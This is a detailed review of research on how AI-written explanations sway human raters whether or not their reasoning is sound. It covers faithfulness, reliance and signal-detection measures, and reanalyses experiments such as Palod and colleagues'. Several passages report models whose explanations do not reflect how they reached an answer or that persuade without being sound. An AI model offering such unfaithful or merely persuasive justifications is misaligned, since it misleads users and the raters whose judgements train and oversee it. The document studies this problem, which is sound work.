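# How AI-generated explanations persuade human raters whether or not the reasoning is sound

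## What an AI explanation is and what makes one sound

An AI explanation, or justification, is the text that an AI system shows in support of an answer or a decision. Chatbots can write fluent explanations for almost any question. People read them to decide whether to believe the answer. Their judgments matter because they may act on the advice and because developers use ratings of this kind to train later models. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to test whether giving reasons can raise people's confidence in an answer even when the reasons are bad.

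Calling an explanation "good" can mean several things. For example, a chatbot asked whether a platypus lays eggs (it does) might reply in any of these four ways.

| Reply | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes. The platypus is a monotreme, and monotremes lay eggs. | Right | Sound |
| Yes. The platypus descends from birds, as its bill shows, and birds lay eggs. | Right | Unsound |
| No. The platypus is a mammal, and nearly all mammals bear live young. | Wrong | Sound |
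| No. The platypus is a marsupial, and marsupials bear live young. | Wrong | Unsound |

An explanation is sound when its premises are true and its steps support the conclusion. The bird explanation is unsound because the platypus does not descend from birds, so a reader who accepts it gets the right answer but a false belief about ancestry. The steps of the marsupial explanation support its conclusion, but it has a false premise. The mammal explanation is sound even though its answer is wrong. Both premises are true and make "no" very likely, but the platypus is one of the few exceptions. Logicians usually call an argument sound only if its conclusion follows with certainty, which rules out a false conclusion. The definition here is broader because most everyday reasons fall short of proof, and a definition that excluded them all would be of little use.

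In mathematics, sound reasoning leads to a wrong answer much less often, because each step is supposed to guarantee the next. It can still happen if the model slips at the end. *VERIFY* (2025), a benchmark for visual reasoning, found models that reasoned correctly and then gave an incorrect answer.

Right answers with unsound reasoning are common. On the 146 olympiad problems in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), language models gave the right final answer 80.1% of the time, but human checkers passed the reasoning only 39.7% of the time. So about half of the right answers had sound reasoning behind them, and in one group of problems none did. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three small models and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. Memorization may be part of the cause. *Curing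 Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes derivations that break down and then jump to the correct result. When the model had to answer without any working, the correct result still appeared among its top candidates often enough to suggest that it had seen some of the answers in training. The rates in these studies come from small models and models from 2025, and stronger systems may well do better.

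### Faithful and plausible

Someone with enough knowledge can check soundness from the text alone, but faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the model that produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Suppose the sentence "the platypus lays eggs" appears thousands of times in a model's training data, and the model produces "yes" from memory. If it then adds the monotreme explanation, the reply is correct and sound but unfaithful, because the classification played no part in the answer. If a model instead answers "no" because it associates mammals with live birth, the mammal explanation is faithful but the answer is wrong. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From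 Plausible to Actionable*, make the same point about language models generally.

A reader cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and human ratings measure plausibility instead.

Researchers run tests on the model instead, and the results are mixed. In one test, a model names a change to its input that would reverse its answer, and researchers make the change to see whether the answer reverses. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the pass rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. For the best models, the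 explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, though size made no clear difference among proprietary models. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own state changed with the surrounding wording even though the state stayed the same.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests that alter the input work for language models at all, because deleting a comma can change the output, and a model may still predict a sentiment after every word that conveys sentiment is removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that each test is a proxy with its own assumptions and that conclusions vary across tasks and models, so a faithfulness score applies only to the test that produced it.

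Plausibility depends on the reader. The marsupial explanation will seem reasonable to someone who remembers that the platypus lives in Australia, but a zoologist will reject it. Herrewijnen and colleagues give a medical example in which technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. They want researchers to record raters' expertise, and a plausibility rating is hard to interpret without it.

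Papers on AI explanations use "correct" and "faithful" in different senses. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "correctness" to mean faithfulness to the model. *GRACE* (2026) counts a step as unfaithful when it departs from the source material given to the model, and reports that 49.5% of the pieces of reasoning with at least one such step still reached the correct answer. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) uses "incorrect explanation" to mean one that is factually wrong or misleading, which is close to "unsound".

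### Traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations

People now see three kinds of AI explanation. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. A summary condenses the trace. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and is meant to justify it. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries and withhold the traces.

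Whether an explanation is written before or after the answer affects its faithfulness. A model generates its answer with the trace already in its context, so the trace can influence the answer, but it isn't necessarily a full or accurate record of the computation. A summary can add its own errors to those of an unfaithful trace. The writer of a post-hoc explanation starts from the answer and looks for reasons to support it, which is possible even when the answer is wrong.

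Palod and colleagues produced all three kinds for their experiment. DeepSeek R1 generated the answers and the traces, GPT-4o-mini summarised the traces, and DeepSeek V3, which had taken no part in reaching the answers, wrote the post-hoc explanations. Participants still found the post-hoc explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had arrived at the answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 64.0% for the summaries and 56.5% for the traces. The exact gaps are uncertain because each condition had 25 people, but if a sense of understanding tracked access to the process, one would expect the opposite order.

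### Who the raters are

Raters, the people who judge explanations, fall roughly into three groups. Annotators are paid workers whose judgements become training data, most famously in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators check outputs against a standard, like the people who went through the olympiad solutions line by line. Users must decide whether to act on what the AI tells them.

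Annotators are often asked which explanation they prefer or whether an explanation is acceptable. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues worked with GPT-3, an early large language model. They showed crowdworkers a question with its right answer and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. In a further study, crowdworkers scored single explanations on seven qualities, including overall acceptability. Acceptability correlated at 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the answer, 0.17 with factual truth and 0.05 with new information, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These correlations are weak, and GPT-3 scored near the ceiling on grammar and truth, which leaves little variation to correlate. Still, these workers did not treat "acceptable" as meaning "sound". Wiegreffe and colleagues then used yes-or-no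 acceptability judgements to train a filter that picks out explanations people will accept.

They supplied the right answer because, in pilot studies, they had found it hard not to mark down an explanation when they disagreed with the answer it defended. The correctness of an answer, or the rater's opinion of it, can affect a rating meant to judge only the reasons.

Experiments that put people in the position of users measure more. Palod and colleagues had participants judge whether each answer was correct, then rate their confidence, their trust and the helpfulness of the explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) recorded whether people agreed with the answer, how confident they were, how good they thought the justification was and how likely they were to ask a follow-up question. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*,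 Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied reliance, meaning what people do with the advice. Their 320 participants made predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, and the researchers counted how often participants followed the AI.

Only some of the questions researchers ask raters have correct answers. When a rater judges whether an answer is correct, researchers can mark that judgement right or wrong, and from many such judgements they can compute how well the rater distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A single preference, verdict of "acceptable" or trust rating of 6 out of 7 is neither right nor wrong.

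### Two routes to persuasion

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, is persuasion researchers' standard account of when people attend to the quality of reasons. "Elaboration" means thinking through the content of a message. People who are able and willing to do that take the central route, which means they weigh the arguments and are not persuaded by weak ones. Others take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the source's apparent expertise or the message's length. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes the peripheral route as the default because it takes less effort. The number of arguments can also serve as a cue, and a classic experiment tested this. According to *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), a larger number of arguments adds credibility for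 readers with little motivation, even if the arguments are superficial.

Raters need the ability to check an explanation as well as the motivation. Palod and colleagues paid participants a bonus for each correct judgement, but they chose high-school graduates and gave them problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam, so that most could follow the vocabulary without being able to verify the solution. Raters in that position can try to take the central route and judge the argument on its merits, but they lack the knowledge to do so.

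The model therefore predicts that ratings will follow the cues when raters cannot check an explanation. A longer or more expert-looking explanation should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, without helping raters tell them apart. Experts, who can check, should benefit from the same text. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) draws this contrast between experts and other readers, though its experiments used language models as judges. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) comes closer to a test. In that study, longer explanations changed people's confidence in the answers but did not improve their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

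Better decisions alone do not prove that people assessed the reasons, because cues are sometimes informative, and raters can then do well by relying on them without following any reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

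### What most experiments vary

To test whether raters respond to soundness, experimenters have to change the reasoning but keep the answer the same, and few have done so. Spitzer and colleagues sorted earlier work by whether the AI's advice was correct and whether its explanation was, listing 21 works with correct explanations and five with incorrect ones. Some of that sorting is debatable, since an explanation for a wrong answer usually has a fault, but the imbalance is large. In research on human understanding, Baer and colleagues found only three studies that had directly manipulated the correctness of explanations.

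More often, studies vary the answer and the reasoning together. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), a simulated AI solved mazes and was right 80% of the time. When it was right, the explanation traced the true path. When it was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it could catch the error. This is a fair test of explanations whose faults are visible and coincide with wrong answers, but it leaves out bad explanations for correct answers and good explanations for incorrect ones. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) called for those missing combinations. Marusich and colleagues instead varied how persuasive the style was and did not control whether the AI was right.

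Spitzer and colleagues did hold the answer fixed. Their 160 participants classified buildings by architectural style, and of those who received correct advice with an explanation, some read a correct explanation and others an incorrect one. The incorrect explanations made people worse at the task when they later had to do it alone. Because the advice was correct, it gave them no sign that the explanation was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports from earlier research that when a correct decision comes with a flawed explanation, most people do not immediately doubt the decision and try to reconcile the flaw with it. For example, someone who already knows that the platypus lays eggs may not question the remark about birds.

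## How studies separate persuasion from soundness

Few experiments change the reasoning while keeping the answer the same, so most of the evidence comes from comparing how people respond to right and wrong answers. An explanation that merely persuades will make people accept both more often, while one that helps them judge quality will widen the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Many common measures cannot distinguish these two effects, and researchers have sometimes drawn conclusions that their own data do not support.

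### Rating scales

Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "I trust the AI system's outputs", usually on a scale of 1 to 7. If the average rises when researchers add explanations, people felt more trust, but the increase could come from good reasons, fluent prose or length. Researchers learn more by comparing the ratings people give to right and wrong answers, because a large gap would suggest that raters had noticed some difference between them.

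Another problem is that preferences depend on what the explanation is compared with. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare GPT-3's explanations of commonsense questions with human-written ones. The workers preferred GPT-3's 78.9% of the time when the human explanations came from a collection with many ungrammatical entries, but 45.7% of the time when they came from another collection. Raters also disagree with each other. Three people judged whether each GPT-3 explanation was acceptable, and all three accepted only 46.3% of the explanations for commonsense questions and 31.5% of those for a second task, about whether one sentence follows from another.

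People's stated reliance on an AI also predicts their behaviour only loosely. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, stated reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. The correlation with how often they used the AI's explanation in their decisions was weaker, at 0.26. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported lower reliance. A low rating may therefore come from someone who checks carefully, and a researcher who treats higher trust as success would count that person as a failure.

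### Following, switching and resisting

For numerical estimates, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a house dates from 1900, the AI says 1940, and the person settles on 1920. The person has moved halfway to the AI's answer, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The standard objection to this measure is that the result would be the same whether the true date was 1900 or 1940. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Schemmer and others, who argued that the measure does not capture whether people can tell good advice from bad.

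Two similar measures apply when people choose between fixed options, though neither accounts for whether the AI was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by scoring the two kinds of success separately. Participants make a first judgement, see the advice and judge again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the resulting pair of ratios, which amount to the following:

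- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose Anna and Ben each sort 100 hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and each disagrees with the AI 30 times. The AI is right in 20 of those cases and wrong in 10. Anna switches to the AI's answer 12 times when it is right and 3 times when it is wrong, for an RAIR of 0.60 and an RSR of 0.70. Ben switches 9 times when it is right and 6 times when it is wrong, for an RAIR of 0.45 and an RSR of 0.40. Both have a switch fraction of 0.5, but Anna chose much better when to switch.

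If an explanation makes people more willing to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, RAIR will rise and RSR will fall. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports roughly this pattern, though the ranges are wide and the two comparisons use different baselines. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that only listed features, and lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation.

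Some researchers measure appropriate reliance with a single score that combines following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. If most of the advice is correct, this score can rise simply because people follow the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one fused recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the recommendation down. Yet their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against treating the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

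Schemmer's two measures have limits too. They ignore every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, even when both were wrong. They also depend on the rater's skill, because a rater who is nearly always right at first leaves few cases for computing RAIR, and those few are likely to be hard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, notes that research on their validity across domains remains limited.

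### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can separate raters' skill from a general readiness to say yes. It uses the hit rate (H), which is the share of right answers that raters accept, and the false acceptance rate (F), which is the share of wrong answers they accept. F alone is a poor measure of skill, since a rater who rejects everything has a perfect F of zero.

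*Beyond AI advice* (2026) computes H and F only from cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. In a task with just two options, a person who disagrees with a correct AI must have been wrong, so H equals Schemmer's RAIR. By the same logic, F equals 1 − RSR. Researchers can also skip the first judgement and compute H and F from all the answers, as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues below.

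From H and F come two measures:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of correctness, that right answers give a stronger impression on average, and that the rater accepts any answer whose impression passes a threshold. The distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers is d', and the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is c. If d' is 0, the rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means the rater leans towards accepting answers.

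A cautious rater who accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones can tell them apart about as well as a generous rater who accepts 84% and 50%. Both have a d' of about 1, but their thresholds differ, with c at about 0.5 for the cautious rater and −0.5 for the generous one. Subtracting the raw percentages is often misleading, because a rater who accepts 98% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones also has a d' of about 1, even though the gap is only 13 points, compared with 34 for the other two.

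These formulas normally score raters' verdicts on answers, not on reasoning. If an explanation says that the platypus lays eggs because it is a bird, a rater who accepts it scores a hit because the answer is correct. To measure sensitivity to soundness, researchers can use the same formulas with H as the share of sound explanations that raters accept and F as the share of unsound explanations they accept.

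*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* uses the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. The gap measures overconfidence, but it can be small even when people can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If a model's confidence averages 70% and a rater is 70% confident in every answer, the average gap is zero, even though the rater is as confident in the wrong answers as in the right ones.

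A shift in c can go unnoticed when accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But c was 0.19 lower among people who received only a recommendation than among those working alone, and 0.34 lower among people who also received an explanation with cues about uncertainty. In a group that could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation, c stayed close to its value for people working alone. Participants with more knowledge of the task had a higher d', but their c was no different. A "hit" in this experiment was a theme correctly detected, so c measured people's readiness to say that a theme was present, which is not quite the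 same as readiness to accept what an AI says.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates two kinds of lost payoff. Reliance loss is what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. The paper applies this to an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which some people saw heatmaps highlighting influential words and others saw the model's accuracy. Both groups had about the same reliance loss, but the people who saw heatmaps had a larger discrimination loss, meaning they were worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

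### A worked example

Palod and colleagues report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so we can try out the formulas on their experiment. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Each person judged the AI's answers to eight exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and four of those answers were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random.

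One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided text with reasons for and against. The researchers borrowed the two-sided format from peer review, where an editor weighs a reviewer's arguments on both sides. The reasons against the answer did not need to identify a real error. In the published example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against it listed slips that a solver might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. The model had up to 250 words for each side, so the two-sided text could be twice as long as the one-sided text, and length may account for some of the difference between them.

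The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, whereas the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. In the table below, the acceptance rates and false trust come from Palod and colleagues, and d' and c are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Participants saw | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d' | c | False trust |
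|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |

For the full trace, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.54) is 0.10. The difference is 0.57, and minus half the sum is −0.39.

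Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". The table fits "persuasive", since c is about 0.2 lower in those two conditions than with the answer alone, but it doesn't fit "not informative". People who saw the full trace separated right from wrong answers as well as people who saw both sides, and the two groups had almost identical accuracy (60.5% and 60.4%). The trace group had a lower threshold for accepting answers, so they accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

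The paper also claims that only the two-sided text both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, compared with the answer alone. But the summary did both too, by 5.6 and 3.2 percentage points, and so did the full trace, though it lowered acceptance of wrong answers by a negligible 0.2 points. The paper's third claim is that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust relative to the answer alone. By its own formula, however, the answer-only group had the worst false trust, at 47.3%. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation, which may be true but also means that the explanations helped.

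One contrast does support the paper's concern. When the AI was wrong, people accepted its answer 58.0% of the time with a one-sided explanation and 46.9% of the time with a two-sided one. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). However, a simpler comparison of the two percentages is also consistent with no difference.

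All of these rankings are uncertain. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, which gives each d' a standard error of about 0.18. The difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 0.26, so even the largest gap, between 0.16 and 0.57, is only about 1.6 standard errors. The shift in c for one-sided explanations is slightly more certain, at about 1.8 standard errors. These calculations treat every judgement as independent, but each person made eight, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

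#### Familiarity

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who claimed to know it had to give their own answer first. How accurately participants judged the AI varied with how much they said they knew.

| Participants saw | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
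| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Trace summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with no explanation. The other two groups did worst without one, with accuracy slightly below the 50% that guessing would give. The paper recommends two-sided explanations for people who are unsure, and these worked best in the middle group. Among people who could not solve the problem, the full trace led to slightly higher accuracy and slightly less false trust than two-sided explanations did. Some of these results must rest on very few judgements. A figure of 61.5%, for example, could come from as few as 13. People also sorted themselves into the three groups, so their reported familiarity may reflect ability or confidence.

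#### Helpfulness

Participants said that 72.4% of the two-sided texts helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, a lower share than for one-sided explanations but a higher one than for traces and summaries. People who found a full trace helpful accepted more of the AI's answers than people who found it unhelpful (86.7% versus 35.6%), but judged fewer of them correctly (55.8% versus 66.7%).

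Acceptance rates for right and wrong answers can be calculated separately from the published percentages. When people found the trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues infer that people become worse at detecting errors as explanations become more convincing. But participants gave their verdict first and rated helpfulness last, so the verdict may have influenced the rating, since someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to call the reasoning behind it helpful. With two-sided texts, by contrast, people were more accurate when they found the text helpful (64.0%) than when they did not (50.9%).

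### Balanced error verifiability

Neither accuracy nor d' shows how much of a rater's success came from the explanation, because the rater might have reached the same verdict without it. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that accounts for this. A rater first judges each answer without its justification. The researchers then sort the answers into four cells by whether the answer is right and whether the rater's first verdict was correct.

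| The answer is | Without the justification, the rater | A good justification leads the rater to |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted it | Notice the error |
| Wrong | Rejected it | Keep rejecting it |
| Right | Rejected it | Come to accept it |
| Right | Accepted it | Keep accepting it |

Each cell's score is the share of verdicts that are correct when the justification is present. Balanced error verifiability is the average of the four scores, weighted equally regardless of how many answers each cell contains. The two verdicts can come from the same rater or different raters.

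If a model is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts everything it produces, the rater's accuracy is 90%. On the balanced measure, the rater scores 1 in both cells with right answers and 0 in both cells with wrong answers. The average is 0.5, the same as guessing, provided each cell contains at least one answer. A justification that has no effect also scores 0.5, because a rater who repeats every earlier verdict scores 1 in the cells where that verdict was correct and 0 in the others.

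Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters for their main experiments, which compared stages of training and ways of rewriting justifications. To check that the models' ratings resembled people's, they recruited 19 university students who had passed a test on spotting errors in mathematical solutions. The study used 40 answers to competition-style problems, ten from each cell. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without, and never saw the same problem twice. They had up to four minutes per problem and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

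The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. With roughly 150 judgements in each condition, a difference of 2.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the justifications did harm. The students were already good at checking the answers, which left the justifications little room to help.

Agreement between the language models and the students depended on whether the models could reason before answering and whether they saw the justification. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.065 when the models judged bare answers immediately, 0.481 when they could reason first, and 0.501 when they saw the justification and answered immediately. Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement as high, although by the usual rule of thumb values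 around 0.5 are moderate. They also chose the settings for their main experiments using these same 40 problems, so agreement on new problems could be lower. The study supports using the models as rough stand-ins for mathematically able students, but gives much less support for using them in place of people who cannot check the answer.

### Design choices

The share of wrong answers in an experiment can change which kind of explanation looks best. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong because, when an AI is nearly always right, people who trust everything are usually right too, and every kind of explanation seems to work. With half the answers wrong, people were 60.4% accurate with two-sided explanations and 58.0% accurate with one-sided ones. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, accuracy would have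 been 66.2% with two-sided explanations and 70.8% with one-sided ones. Accepting every answer would have been 90% accurate. The share of wrong answers does not directly change H, F or d', but it could affect them indirectly, because people may become less watchful when errors are rare.

The mix of right and wrong answers also affects whether a lean towards acceptance is a mistake. Take a rater with a d' of 0.5, close to the best results in the table, who earns the same amount for every correct verdict. If half the answers are wrong, the ideal c is 0. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the ideal c is about −1.7, which means accepting roughly 97% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones. The rater's accuracy is then 70.4%, compared with 70% for accepting everything. A negative c may come from a sensible belief that the AI is usually right rather than from a persuasive explanation. To attribute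 it to the explanation, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same answers without the explanations.

Whether raters can check an answer themselves matters just as much. Palod and colleagues argue that people who can solve a problem don't need the explanation, so their verdicts reveal little about it. They therefore tested people who could not check the solutions. Zhu and colleagues tested students who could often work out whether an answer was right, and found no clear benefit from justifications. The two results concern different people, so they do not conflict. A finding about laypeople reading exam solutions may not hold for an engineer reading the same text.

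Participants also need a reason to try. Someone who earns a flat fee can accept every answer to finish early, and the study would then show a strong lean towards acceptance that the explanations didn't cause. Palod and colleagues paid $3.00 plus $0.25 for each correct verdict. Zhu and colleagues guaranteed 60 yuan for completing the study properly and paid up to 100, mainly according to accuracy. Both schemes reward correct rejections as much as correct acceptances. In medicine or law, accepting a wrong answer may do far more harm than rejecting a right one, so people there may require stronger evidence before accepting an answer.

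Finally, researchers can show each participant one kind of explanation or several. Palod and colleagues showed each person one kind, which prevents participants from comparing formats or guessing what the researchers are testing, but differences between people add noise. Zhu and colleagues showed each person several, so each person serves as their own comparison, though reading one justification may change how they approach the next problem. Showing one kind per person requires many more participants than studies usually recruit. Palod and colleagues would have needed about 80 participants per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the answer alone and the full trace, and about 750 per condition for the difference between the one-sided explanation and the full trace.

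## The number of reasons and the length of the explanation

*The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), the experiment behind this question, did not involve AI. Petty and Cacioppo tested whether a longer list of arguments persuades people who aren't thinking hard about them. According to *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), a Japanese summary of the paper, 168 university students read a message in favour of a new graduation exam. The message gave either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Some students read that the exam would start the next year, when it could affect them, and others that it would start in ten years. All the students then rated the proposal on nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

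Students with nothing at stake favoured a proposed exam more after reading nine arguments than after reading three, and the quality of the arguments made little difference to them. For students who might have to sit the exam, nine strong arguments were more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments were less persuasive than three weak ones. The number of arguments therefore worked as a cue only for the uninvolved students, while the involved students judged the extra arguments on their quality.

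Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn to use length as a cue to a message's strength if the strong messages they meet are usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones. This cue works reasonably well when finding reasons takes writers effort, but it should work less well for chatbots, which can write nine reasons about as easily as three, whether or not the answer is right.

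More arguments can persuade readers more even when the readers aren't just counting them. Chaiken (1980) gave people either two or six arguments and found that the number swayed highly involved readers, while less involved readers relied on simpler rules, such as whether they liked the communicator. This fits with Petty and Cacioppo's result if Chaiken's arguments were good, because a careful reader should find six good arguments more convincing than two. An experiment has to include bad arguments as well to distinguish counting from careful reading.

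In these experiments, a message is "strong" if people who think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, a definition that *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) quotes from Petty and Cacioppo. A fallacy that readers liked would count as strong. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* adds that the materials mix an argument's strength with its valence, roughly how desirable its claims are. An argument that promises a trivial benefit can be weak in this sense even if it is entirely true.

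### One reason or three

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) compared explanations that gave no reasons, one reason or three. The 752 participants played hiring managers. Each studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, once alone and again after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correct decision earned $0.075.

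For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two scores, for education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had a personality fit score, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the correct decision. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score.

In the published example, the AI recommends rejecting a candidate with the lowest level of education and a middling level of experience. The reason given in the one-reason version is that the firm had rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. The three-reason version adds that the firm had hired someone with so little education only when they had the highest level of experience, and that this candidate resembles others it had turned down. The one-reason version is about 60 words long and the three-reason version about 180.

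| Participants had | No reasoning | One reason | Three reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Information the AI lacked | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

The table gives the share of final decisions that agreed with the AI. When participants knew something the AI didn't, one reason raised agreement by 4.0 percentage points, and two more reasons raised it by another 0.4 points. The difference between one reason and three was not significant in either half of the experiment. Agreement in the first half was so high that it had little room to rise, but that can't explain the result in the second half.

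People may have responded to the presence of reasoning and paid little attention to the amount. The extra reasons may also have been poor. In the example, the third reason mostly repeats the first two in general terms. The second refers to the firm's hiring of someone with good education and little experience, which undermines the first because the firm had rejected someone with the same education and more experience. An attentive reader therefore has more grounds to doubt the longer text.

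The way the researchers produced the texts also limits what the study can show about reasoning traces. They gave a language model the AI's full reasoning and asked it for three reasons supporting the final decision, written as if the writer were still working it out. The resulting texts read like traces but are closer to post-hoc explanations, so the findings apply more to lists of supporting reasons than to the hesitations and reversals of an actual trace.

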